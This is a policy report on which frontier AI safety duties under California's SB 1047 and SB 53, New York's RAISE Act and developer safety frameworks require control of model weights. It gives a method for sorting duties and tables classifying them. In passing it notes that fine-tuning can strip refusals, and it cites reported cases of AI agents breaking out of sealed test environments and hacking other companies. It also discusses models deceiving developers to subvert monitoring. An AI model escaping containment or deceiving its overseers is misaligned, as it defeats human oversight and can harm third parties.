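# Which frontier AI safety obligations depend on a developer keeping control of its model weights

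## Model weights, open release and the rules at issue

Frontier AI safety obligations are the duties of companies that build the most capable AI models. Depending on the rule, a company must test its model for dangerous abilities, document it, guard it against theft, monitor how people use it, correct it or withdraw it. A company that runs the model on its own servers can do all of this, but it loses the ability to do some of it if it publishes the model for anyone to download. Legislators, developers and advocates of open AI disagree about which duties a developer can still carry out after publishing a model, and about what the law should require of developers that do so.

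### What weights are

A language model consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. The program converts a user's text into numbers, combines those with the weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for each possible next piece of text. Training starts with arbitrary weights and adjusts them, over a vast amount of text, until the predictions get better. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of a state law discussed below, defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that "helps determine how inputs are transformed into outputs".

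Anyone who has a model's weights can run the model. They can also train it further, which changes the weights and therefore the model's behaviour. Developers use training to make a model refuse dangerous requests, so further training can remove those refusals.

The largest models need expensive hardware to run. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates the hardware cost for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights. At one byte per weight, the model needs 405 gigabytes of graphics-chip memory. That takes at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, which cost at least $200,000 in total, excluding servers. Renting cloud machines avoids the upfront cost, and a model with eight billion weights can run on a personal computer. Cost therefore limits who can run a large downloaded model, but no one needs the developer's cooperation to do so.

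An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, whatever the licence and whether or not the developer also publishes code and training data. A hosted model is one that outsiders can use only through servers that the developer or its partners run.

### What a host can do and a publisher cannot

When someone asks a hosted model for help with a cyberattack, the request goes to the developer's server along with the identity of the account that sent it. A filter, often a second, smaller model, can check the request and reject it before the main model runs. If the main model does answer, another filter can block the answer before it reaches the user. The server can log the exchange, and staff can search the logs for patterns that no single message would reveal, such as one customer splitting a forbidden task into a dozen harmless-looking questions. They can then close the account.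 *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for restricting open release at the frontier, adds that a host can cap the number of requests, update the safeguards and discontinue the model.

When someone runs downloaded weights, the text goes from their keyboard to their own or rented hardware and back, and the developer receives no record of it. A publisher can ship a filter alongside the weights. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) consider such filters well worth shipping but point out that a user can trivially switch them off.

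In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. Customers did not have to do anything, because OpenAI sent their next requests to the previous weights. In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of another model, gpt-oss-120b. Casper and colleagues put its downloads from Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models, at more than three million a month. If evaluators had found the same fault in that model, OpenAI could have posted a corrected file and taken the old one down, but every existing copy would have kept working as before.

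Control of the weights means the developer's practical power to observe, change or stop every running copy of a model. Publishing the weights permanently ends that control. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes release as one-directional, since a company can open a closed model whenever it likes but can never close it again.

A company that serves its model over its own channels has real powers over it, but Tse and colleagues note that even such a company gets only a narrow view of what customers finally do with the output. It can also lose control of the model if someone steals the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on AI risks, found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but it also found that security varied considerably between developers.

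### Degrees of openness, and partial control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* places models on a scale of openness. The least open models, such as Google's Flamingo, are not available to anyone outside the developer. Next are models that people can use only through a particular application, such as the image generator Midjourney v7, followed by models that other companies' software can send requests to through an API. Some developers also let customers use the API to fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own data. In all these cases, the weights stay on servers run by the developer or a partner. Developers of more open models offer the weights for download, as Meta did with Llama 4 and DeepSeek with R1. Developers of the most open models also release the training data and code and place no restrictions on use.

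People often call any downloadable model "open source". Strictly, an open-source model must include more than its weights, and most models given the label come without their training data or training code. The distinction matters for some legal exemptions but has little bearing on control, which the developer loses once downloading starts. A licence does not restore that control. Meta attaches conditions to the use of its Llama models, which may give it a legal claim against a user it can identify, but they do not help it find out who is running a copy or stop them.

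Many developers both publish their weights and host the model themselves. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, observed that most developers of the leading Chinese models do this, sometimes selling access much more cheaply than American rivals. For DeepSeek's v3, Solaiman and colleagues list both the hardware needed to run it privately, eight Nvidia H200 chips, and the price per token of using it through an API. The developer of such a model can log, filter, ban and swap on its own servers, as described above. It has none of these powers over downloaded copies, so a customer it bans can rent the chips and keep using the model.

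A developer that releases its model's weights but also runs the model on its own servers has only partial control. A rule requiring it to "monitor the model" is easy to satisfy if the rule covers only the copy on those servers, and impossible if it covers all copies. A few words in the rule can determine which reading applies.

A model line can also switch between closed and open weights. According to *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026), Meta offered Muse Spark 1.1 only through an API from July 2026 and planned to publish the weights of the next version.

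### Three bodies of rules

American states have written the first body of rules. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). New York's governor signed the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in December 2025 and a heavily rewritten version in March 2026, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The rewritten act is very close to California's law and uses identical definitions. Both laws apply to a "frontier model", meaning a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic), counting both the original training run and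 the developer's later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall only on a "large frontier developer", whose annual revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller companies with a model above the compute threshold have a few duties, mostly disclosure and incident reporting.

Both laws cover open-weight models. They define "deploy" as making a model available to someone else for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", and people who download a model can modify and copy it. Illinois has since enacted its own frontier law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares it with the other two. All three could be short-lived, because in September 2026 senators were negotiating a federal bill that would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington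 block unsafe models*, 2026).

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 applies in all member states. Its duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the heavier ones cover only models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. It has no revenue test, so a small company with a large enough model is covered. The Act states these duties in general terms, so the European Commission had independent experts write a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, that details how a provider might meet them. Signing the Code is voluntary, but providers must comply with the Act whether or not they sign.

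Some models fall between the European threshold of 10^25 operations and the American threshold of 10^26. Meta reported about 3.8 × 10^25 operations for Llama 3.1 405B, which puts it above the European threshold and well below the American one. The number of open-weight publishers that the thresholds cover today is relevant to the claims about burden discussed near the end of this report.

The third body of rules consists of safety frameworks, which developers write themselves. A safety framework is a published document that sets out which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Most have an if-then form. For example, if tests show that a model could give a novice serious help with a biological weapon, the company will add filters and tighten security before it lets anyone use the model. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness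 Framework are well-known examples. These frameworks began as voluntary promises, but California and New York now require large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with one. In New York, under the text in the New York State Senate bill, a company that breaks its own framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A company's promise to monitor its users, written with a hosted model in mind, may therefore now be legally binding.

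Many such sentences are written with a hosted model in mind. Tse and colleagues, who work at the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI and at Z.AI, which develops the open-weight GLM models, reviewed an existing framework that Concordia had written with Shanghai AI Lab. They found that many of its protocols assume the developer can restrict access, monitor use or roll back a release. That finding deserves some weight because Z.AI publishes frontier weights itself and neither organisation is hostile to the practice.

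### The dispute in 2026

In July 2026 some American officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July a group of companies led by Nvidia responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Lichtenberg (2026) reported for Fortune that it had 25 signatories that day. Google and OpenAI, which mostly sell closed models, signed over the weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), and by 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories. They asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models", but conceded that developers cannot control weights once they are published and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

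Anthropic did not sign. In a company statement a few days later, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied ever wanting a ban on open weights and called for mandatory safety testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, made a similar argument in August. He thought banning open models was a terrible idea, but he saw publication as a business decision that should not lower a developer's duty to reduce risk. He also objected that the US government's new voluntary review of AI models apparently excludes open-weight models.

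In *Supporting Openness & Safety*, Slater (2026) proposes a different principle, that obligations should follow what each party actually knows and controls. He thinks too many proposals assume a single company that makes a product, controls its distribution and can govern what happens next. He also does not want an exemption for open developers.

These positions are closer than the dispute over the letter suggests. MacCarthy and Slater would probably agree about a test that a developer runs before release, because the developer still holds the only copy and can do whatever a host can do. They disagree about duties that apply after release. If publishing the weights does not reduce a duty to monitor, the developer is in breach from the first download. But if duties depend on control, a company can escape this one by publishing. How often these problems arise depends on how many duties apply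 after release, which nobody can tell without reading the rules clause by clause.

Developers continue to release capable open-weight models. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, September 2026) names four Chinese models, GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8, among the capable open-weight models then available. It also cites an estimate from the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models trail the best closed models by only four to seven months in cyber capabilities. Two Western companies that signed the July letter have since released open-weight models. The French company Mistral published the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October (The Next Web, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, 2026). Amazon released Ergo on 1 December and is pitching it as an American alternative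 to the Chinese models (The Rundown AI, *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*, 2026).

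## How to test whether an obligation needs control of the weights

Two readers of the same safety rule can disagree about whether a company that publishes its weights could comply with it, often because one relies on the name of a duty and the other on its wording. If both ask the same questions about each duty, in the same order, they can at least find where they disagree. Researchers have already classified parts of this field, but to answer other questions.

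### Two earlier sortings

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists what a developer can do if a model proves dangerous after deployment. Its table sorts these corrections by what they restrict: who may use the model, how often, with which features, for what purposes, or whether anyone may use it at all. O'Brien, Ee and Williams warn that these restrictions are largely unenforceable for open models such as Llama 2, so the table is a good inventory of the powers a developer gives up by publishing the weights. It does not cover duties to test, document and report.

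In *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Science, 2024), Bommasani and colleagues sorted policies by how they affect open developers compared with closed ones. A policy brief with the same title, summarised in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), mainly advised judging open models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add to what closed models or older technologies already pose. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) describes policies that make a developer responsible for downstream use as "intrinsically challenging, if not impossible" for open developers to meet. That seems right for some duties and too broad for others, since responsibility for downstream use could mean anything from reporting an accident to preventing it.

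The test in this section applies to a smaller unit, the single act, and does not consider cost. The only question is whether a developer could perform the act with no power over copies of the weights that other people hold.

### Why two classes are not enough

California's SB 1047 shows the problem with sorting duties by date, into those due by release and those that continue afterwards. The bill would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. The legislature passed it in August 2024, the governor vetoed it a month later, and CalMatters' bill tracker, *SB 1047* (2024), lists it as failed.

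The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) required a developer to do at least eight things after releasing a model. The developer had to keep its safety protocol on file, review the protocol every year, publish any material change within 30 days, re-evaluate its safeguards every year and hire an outside auditor every year. It also had to send the state's Attorney General a statement of compliance within 30 days of release, send another each year, and report safety incidents within 72 hours of learning of them. A company that had published its weights and hosted nothing could have done all eight. Sorting obligations by whether they apply before or after release would group these eight with a duty to switch off every copy in the world, which no company that had published its weights could perform.

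The finer sorting has four classes, and SB 1047 supplies an example of each:

- A release-time duty is one that a developer can fully perform by the moment it publishes the weights. Before release, the developer had to assess whether its model could cause a "critical harm", such as a weapon attack with mass casualties.
- A continuing duty without control recurs after release but concerns only the developer's own documents, staff or knowledge. The yearly review of the safety protocol belongs here.
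- A control-dependent duty is one that a developer can meet only by observing, changing or stopping copies that others hold. The bill's original shutdown clause, on its literal reading, was such a duty.
- A conditional duty sounds control-dependent, but its wording limits it, for example to copies that the developer runs itself. The shutdown clause had become one by the time the bill passed.

A duty that applies before release can still be very hard to meet. SB 1047 required developers to take reasonable care, before release, to implement safeguards against critical harm from the model and its "derivatives", which included versions that other people had fine-tuned with compute up to a set limit. A June 2024 draft set that limit at 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the compute that brought a model under the bill. In *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for legislators, the Assembly Committee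 on Privacy and Consumer Protection doubted that anyone could guarantee safety across that range. The committee estimated that fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens (pieces of text) is enough to start changing a model's behaviour, whereas GPT-4's training took 13 trillion, according to leaked figures. A developer that could not make such a model safe enough could not release it, but everything the duty required of the developer came before the first download.

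### The six steps

1. Split the provision into single acts. SB 1047 required protections against unauthorised access to a model, misuse of it and unsafe modification of it, all in one sentence. A publisher can keep thieves away from its weights until release, after which there is nothing left to steal. It cannot keep downloaders from retraining the model. One verdict on the whole sentence would be wrong about part of it. Some provisions simply tell a developer to follow its own safety protocol, and those have no class until someone splits up the protocol.

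2. Name the verb and its object. The object may be a document, the developer's own systems or copies that others hold. A change of verb can change the class even when the subject stays the same. While California was drafting SB 53, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed that developers disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control. They would not have had to keep that ability, as they would under SB 1047, so a publisher could comply by writing one true sentence.

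3. Find the last moment at which the developer can perform the act. The opening words of a provision are a poor guide to this. SB 1047 listed a number of duties under the words "Before beginning to initially train a covered model", and one of them was an annual review. Another was to keep the protocol on file for as long as the model was available to the public, plus five years. Published weights may stay available for good, so that duty might never end. It still takes nothing more than a file.

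4. Ask what information the act needs, and whether a developer without usage logs could have it. O'Brien and colleagues describe an imaginary case in which people use a hosted model to destabilise a small country, and the company finds out from journalists. A publisher could have read the same newspapers. The company's response was to cap the number of requests per hour, which a publisher could not have done. Learning of an incident and acting on it therefore need separate entries.

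5. Look for limiting words. "Controlled by the developer" narrows the object, and it does so fairly exactly. "Becomes aware" or "within 72 hours of learning" narrows the duty to what the developer happens to know. "Appropriate", "reasonable" and "as necessary" narrow the effort, but by an amount that nobody knows until a regulator or court decides. A sorter should copy the words out, because the classification may rest on them.

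6. Assign the class. If the last moment for the act falls at or before publication, the duty is a release-time one. If it falls later, cross out the limiting words and read the provision again. A duty that a publisher could still perform is a continuing duty without control. If crossing out the words makes it impossible for a publisher, the duty is conditional. A duty that was impossible even with the words left in is control-dependent.

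With the phrase about learning crossed out, SB 1047's incident-reporting duty would have required a report within 72 hours of every incident affecting the model, including incidents on machines the developer didn't know about. A developer that had published its weights could comply only because of that phrase, so the duty was conditional. The yearly protocol review doesn't depend on such a phrase. The difference matters when a legislature amends a law, because deleting a few words can turn a conditional duty into one that requires control of the weights.

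### The shutdown clause of SB 1047

Lawmakers are again asking for AI kill switches. Frazier (2026) argues in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains dangerously unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when. SB 1047 is a good case to practise on because its drafters defined "full shutdown" in at least four ways within seven months, while the duty itself hardly changed. Before training, a developer had to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown", and whether that required control of the weights depended on the definition.

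The shutdown provisions of the California Legislature's bill, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), required a developer to build a means of stopping the model and to describe in its safety protocol when it would use it. A developer can write that description without controlling the weights. But the means of stopping had to cover the model and "all copies and derivative models" on all computers and storage devices "within custody, control, or possession of a person", which the bill defined as any individual, company or other nongovernmental group. Read literally, this requirement covered every downloaded copy outside government.

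The shutdown duty ran from before training until the developer could make a "positive safety determination", a finding that it could reasonably exclude hazardous capabilities, even allowing for later modification by others. A developer that could make this finding was free of the duty and could publish the weights. For a model that never qualified, the duty had no end date. The phrase "custody, control, or possession" did little to limit the duty, because the custodian could be anyone. Performing the duty would have meant knowing where every copy was, which a publisher does not know, so on this wording it depended on control of the weights.

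On a milder reading, "a person" meant whoever was carrying out the shutdown. The blogger thezvi, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, believed this had been the intention from the start, which may well be right. But a developer facing penalties has to plan around the literal wording, so whoever sorts the obligations should classify this one by that wording and note the milder reading.

The 5 June version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) made the first repair. It replaced "a person" with the model's developer or "a person that operates a computing cluster", meaning a very large set of linked machines such as a cloud company owns. It also exempted models received under a licence that the licensor neither granted at its discretion nor negotiated separately, such as an ordinary public download licence. A bank could have negotiated its own licence for a model and run the weights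 on a rented cluster, while a stranger downloaded the same file under the public licence and ran it on the same cluster. The developer would then have needed a way to stop the bank's copy but not the stranger's, although it could stop neither.

Later in June the committee replaced this with a list that defined a full shutdown as stopping any of three things: the training of a covered model, "a covered model", and "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer". The committee wanted to exclude derivatives beyond the developer's control, and to let developers build the switch into the hardware instead of the model. Because the bill counted an unmodified copy as a derivative, the duty probably didn't cover a downloaded copy. But the list didn't limit "a covered model" to models the developer controlled, and "any of" suggested that stopping one item might be enough.

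The August text fixed both points. thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047* reproduces the change from "any" to "all", and the words "controlled by a developer" now followed "a covered model" as well. The developer still had to build the switch before training, and because it had to re-evaluate its capabilities every year, the switch had to go on working. But the duty now covered only models and derivatives under the developer's control, so the only information needed was a list of the developer's own machines and rented servers. Without the words "controlled by a developer", the duty would extend to every copy again, so it was conditional on control. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* gives the same interpretation, that other people's copies of released weights are not under the developer's control and the shutdown requirement therefore does not extend to them.

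| Version (2024) | What a full shutdown had to stop | A copy on a stranger's own computer | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February | All copies and derivatives on the devices of "a person" | Covered, read literally | Control-dependent |
| 5 June | Copies held by the developer or a cluster operator, except under standard public licences | Not covered | Conditional, but control-dependent for some privately licensed copies |
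| Committee text, June | Training, "a covered model", and derivatives the developer controls | Probably not covered | Conditional, with a gap in the wording |
| Final text, August | Training, and models and derivatives the developer controls | Not covered | Conditional |

Many people missed the change. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* lists the four most significant false claims about the bill, one of which concerns the scope of the "kill switch". That claim was false of the August text, but the February wording gave it some basis.

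The amendment had a drawback. The law would no longer hold developers responsible for being unable to shut down a published model. thezvi, a supporter of the bill, pointed this out and called it a special exemption for open models. That is not quite accurate, because the wording applied to every developer, so a company whose weights had been stolen would not have had to shut down the thief's copy either. He is right, though, that publishing a model shrinks the set of copies the duty covers.

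Some of those copies would have fallen under a different duty. The final bill also required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down the machines of any customer who used enough computing power to train a covered model, including machines on which the customer was running a model. A cloud company can do this whether or not the customer downloaded the weights, so the duty fell on a party that could carry it out. This is close to Slater's preferred principle that obligations should follow control. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, similarly holds that export controls can still work after weights are published if they apply at the right chokepoints. A copy on a private computer would have escaped both of SB 1047's shutdown duties.

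Remedies should be tested as well as duties. The June draft of SB 1047 allowed a court, after harm or an imminent threat, to order a full shutdown or the deletion of a model and its weights. For a published model, an order to the developer could have affected only the developer's own copies. The August amendments removed the explicit mention of these two remedies, according to Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for one of the bill's sponsors.

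### Common errors

The most common mistake is probably to classify a duty by its heading or a summary. The official digest at the front of SB 1047's final text mentions the capability to enact "a full shutdown, as defined", but the decisive words are in the definition, several pages later. A reader who stopped at the digest would have classified the duty as dependent on control of the weights. Replacing each defined term with its definition, then checking whether the classification still holds, catches this mistake. An entry that cites no operative verb was probably based on a heading.

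Someone sorting obligations can mistake a list of examples for requirements. For example, an industry guide might recommend the corrections that O'Brien and colleagues collected, such as user bans and request limits, which they offered as options for developers to choose from and combine. The February text of SB 1047 could have made such a guide binding, because it required a developer without a positive safety determination to "implement all covered guidance", which included industry best practices. The August text required the developer only to "consider" best practices. An entry shows this error if it relies on a phrase that follows "such as" or "including" and no "shall" governs that phrase.

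The word "lifecycle" is not enough to show that an obligation depends on control of the weights, even though a model's life continues after release. The sorter still has to identify the act the obligation requires. SB 1047 used the term in its definition of the safety protocol, a set of documented procedures for managing risks across a model's "life cycle". The developer's duties were to write the protocol, follow it, review it each year and publish it. A developer can address a risk that arises late in a model's life through an early decision, including a decision not to release the model.

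Control by licence is different from control of the weights, but the two are easily confused, and SB 1047's drafters came close to confusing them in their June exception. Many open developers attach rules of use to their models. They can write these rules at release, but *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) points out that many developers who tried to enforce them would face substantial legal barriers. One way to tell the two kinds of control apart is to ask whether the model would keep running for a user who ignored the licence.

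Finally, someone sorting obligations can forget that the developer may also run the model. An entry that reads "does not apply to open-weight models" usually contains this error. Under the August shutdown clause, a company that published its weights and also sold access through its own servers still had to be able to shut those servers down. An earlier draft of SB 1047 had a related problem, because it exempted derivative models from most duties and counted an unmodified copy as a derivative. The committee noticed that a developer could copy its own model onto other hardware and claim the exemption, and closed the loophole by making developers responsible for both models and derivatives. For a developer that both publishes and hosts a model, the entry for a conditional duty should state which copies the duty covers, and the developer has to comply in full for those copies.

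## Sorting California's and New York's frontier AI laws, and other state bills

SB 53, the frontier law that California enacted, has no shutdown clause. A California Legislature analysis describes it as "much narrower than its predecessor", SB 1047, and as relying on transparency to keep developers safe and accountable. Most of its duties therefore concern documents and are easy to sort. The provisions on safety incidents are harder to sort because the drafters did not specify how they apply when a model runs on someone else's computer.

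### SB 53, duty by duty

The table sorts every duty that SB 53 places on developers, based on the full text in AGORA's archive. It leaves out developers' option to follow an equivalent federal reporting rule instead of California's. Sections that start with 22757 are in the state's Business and Professions Code, and those that start with 1107 are in its Labor Code. "Large" means a developer above the revenue threshold, and "all" means anyone who has trained a model above the compute threshold.

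| Section | What the developer must do | Who | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22757.12(a) | "Write" and "publish" a framework covering ten matters | Large | Continuing, without control |
| 22757.12(a) | "Implement" and "comply with" that framework | Large | None until someone splits up the framework |
| 22757.12(b)(1) | "Review" the framework at least yearly and "update" it as appropriate | Large | Continuing, without control |
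| 22757.12(b)(2) | "Publish" any material change, with reasons, within 30 days | Large | Continuing, without control |
| 22757.12(c)(1) | "Publish" a transparency report before or at deployment | All | Release-time |
| 22757.12(c)(2) | "Include" summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | Large | Release-time |
| 22757.12(d) | "Transmit" summaries of internal-use risk assessments, normally every three months | Large | Continuing, without control |
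| 22757.12(e) | Not "make" materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or (large developers) the framework | All | Continuing, without control |
| 22757.12(f)(2) | "Describe" and justify redactions, and "retain" the full text for five years | All | Continuing, without control |
| 22757.13(c)(1) | "Report" a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it | All | Conditional |
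| 22757.13(c)(2) | "Disclose" an incident within 24 hours of discovering that it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All | Conditional |
| 1107.1(a)–(b) | Not gag or punish safety staff who report dangers or violations | All | Continuing, without control |
| 1107.1(d) | "Provide" those staff with notice of their rights | All | Continuing, without control |
| 1107.1(e) | "Provide" an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates to whoever used it | Large | Continuing, without control |

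SB 53's civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies only to large developers, so a smaller company that neglects its reports does not face one under that law.

It helps to cross out limiting words before choosing a class, because they can wrongly seem necessary for a developer that publishes its weights to comply. The quarterly summaries, for example, cover only risk from "internal use". Without that phrase, a developer would have to send the state a summary of every catastrophic-risk assessment it made, which it could still do after publishing the weights.

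SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a model will materially contribute to a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a mass-casualty weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user. Deployment includes publication, so a developer that publishes its weights has to consider what others might do with them when it assesses risk.

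The definition leaves out risk from information that is publicly accessible in a similar form from a textbook or any other source that is not a foundation model, the law's term for a broadly trained general-purpose model. A publisher therefore cannot discount information that is available only from a rival's open model. The marginal-risk approach that Bommasani and colleagues recommend would discount that information too.

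### The ten matters in the framework

The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten matters:

1. adopting national, international and industry standards
2. setting and assessing thresholds for dangerous capabilities
3. applying mitigations based on those assessments
4. reviewing the assessments and mitigations before deployment or extensive internal use
5. using third parties to assess risks and mitigations
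6. revisiting and updating the framework
7. securing "unreleased model weights" against modification or transfer
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. governing all this internally
10. managing risk from internal use of its models

A publisher can truthfully describe all ten, so writing the descriptions never requires control of the weights, but carrying out the practices described may. The developer finishes capability tests and the pre-deployment review before uploading the file. Governance, standards and internal use stay inside the company. SB 53 lets the developer choose its mitigations, which could include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, which a developer finishes before release, or filtering users' requests, which only a host can enforce.

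The word "unreleased" determines how the security practice is classified. A hosted model's weights remain unreleased for as long as the company serves the model, so the framework has to cover their protection for years. For a published model, the practice ends when the weights are uploaded, which makes it a release-time matter, although the company must still protect its next model and any internal version it keeps back. Without the word "unreleased", a company that publishes its weights would have to describe how it stops outsiders from modifying weights that anyone can download.

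### Publication as deployment

A publisher must publish its transparency report by the time it uploads the model, because "deploy" includes making a model available for modification and copying. The basic report is short. It gives the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the supported languages and output types, the intended uses and any general conditions of use. A publisher has to state its licence conditions but does not have to enforce them. The contact channel may be more useful to a publisher than to a host, because a company without usage logs learns of problems mostly when someone reports them.

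The developer must produce a new report when it deploys a "substantially modified version" of the model. If it finds a fault and posts a corrected file, it could therefore need a new report, depending on how its own framework defines a substantial modification.

If a downloader modifies a model, SB 53 does not require the original developer to publish a transparency report on the new version, because the original developer does not deploy it. The downloader usually doesn't have to publish one either. A "frontier developer" must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computing power on the model to pass the compute threshold, and fine-tuning takes a tiny fraction of that. For example, if a small company removes a published model's refusals and posts the result, no one has to publish a transparency report on that version.

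### Incidents on a stranger's computer

Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of "discovering" it. The duty therefore depends on the developer discovering the incident, as the duty in SB 1047 depended on the developer learning of it. No separate provision requires developers to look for incidents. Members of the public may also report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, so the office could hear of one before the developer does.

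SB 53 counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their unauthorised modification or exfiltration (copying out), that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

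**Unauthorised access.** Once the weights are public, everyone has permission to access them, and copying them is not theft. Unauthorised modification is harder to rule out. Suppose a publisher's licence forbids removing the model's safeguards, and a downloader removes them and injures someone with the modified model. The modification was unauthorised, so on a literal reading the publisher must report the injury once it discovers it. If the licence had allowed any modification, the same injury would not be reportable under this heading. The stricter licence would therefore produce more reportable incidents without giving the publisher any more control over the copies. A regulator could avoid this odd result by reading "unauthorized" to mean break-ins only, but the text does not require that reading.

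**Loss of control.** The definition does not specify whose control, but the definition of catastrophic risk mentions a model evading the control of its "developer or user", which suggests that control by whoever is running the model also counts. On that reading, a developer that published its weights must report if it learns that a downloaded copy escaped its user's control and hurt someone. It need not report under this heading if the user deliberately used the model to hurt someone, because nobody lost control. If only the developer's control counted, publishing the weights would itself be a loss of control, and the developer would have to report any injury that a downloaded copy caused. That seems a strained reading, because publishing is a deliberate decision.

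Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, mentions several recent cases in which developers' AI agents broke out of supposedly sealed test environments and hacked other companies. Under SB 53's injury requirement, those cases would not count as loss of control unless someone died or was hurt, though an agent that deceived its developer might fall under the fourth heading. That heading can hardly apply to a stranger's copy of the model, because the developer has no controls or monitoring there to subvert.

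SB 53 requires a developer to report incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models", but other people may retrain a downloaded model several times before it causes harm. The law has no counterpart to SB 1047's "derivatives", so whether a heavily altered copy is still one of the developer's models is open to argument. A cautious developer would report the incident anyway, since the report only requires a short statement. Under either reading, the duty applies only once the developer discovers the incident.

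SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe how it approaches "identifying and responding to" incidents, but it does not require that the response include stopping the model. A developer that has published its weights can truthfully write that it will collect reports from users, inform the authorities, stop offering the file and post a corrected one, and that it cannot recall copies. Copying a promise to suspend the model from a host's framework would be unwise, because the developer would have to comply with a promise it cannot keep, and the statement might also break the ban on misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. The weakness is that SB 53 sets no minimum standard for a response, so a candid but very thin description would probably satisfy it.

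### What differs in New York

The final RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeats nearly all of SB 53's duties in the same words but has no whistleblower provisions. It requires a developer's framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" the ten matters, while California requires the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" them. A single vague sentence about responding to incidents is therefore riskier in New York.

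New York requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. A publisher that reads a detailed news story about an attack with its model may already have such facts. A host could spend part of the 72 hours checking its logs to see whether its model was involved, but a publisher has no logs to check and may have to report based on the news story. The duty is still conditional, because it depends on what the developer learns.

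A company that hosts another developer's published model may well have the logs, but it has no duty to report incidents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use, license, host or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers under the act. When a published model runs on a rented cloud service, the duty to report therefore falls on the developer, which cannot see the incident, rather than on the host, which perhaps can. SB 1047 at least gave the operators of large computing clusters duties of their own.

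New York also requires large developers to register. To develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, they must file a disclosure statement listing their owners and contacts and pay a share of the oversight office's costs. They must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or the model changes owners. Publishing a model under a licence does not transfer ownership, so it would not trigger a renewal. Developers can meet these continuing duties without controlling the weights. The state opened registration in November 2026, and on 17 November the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

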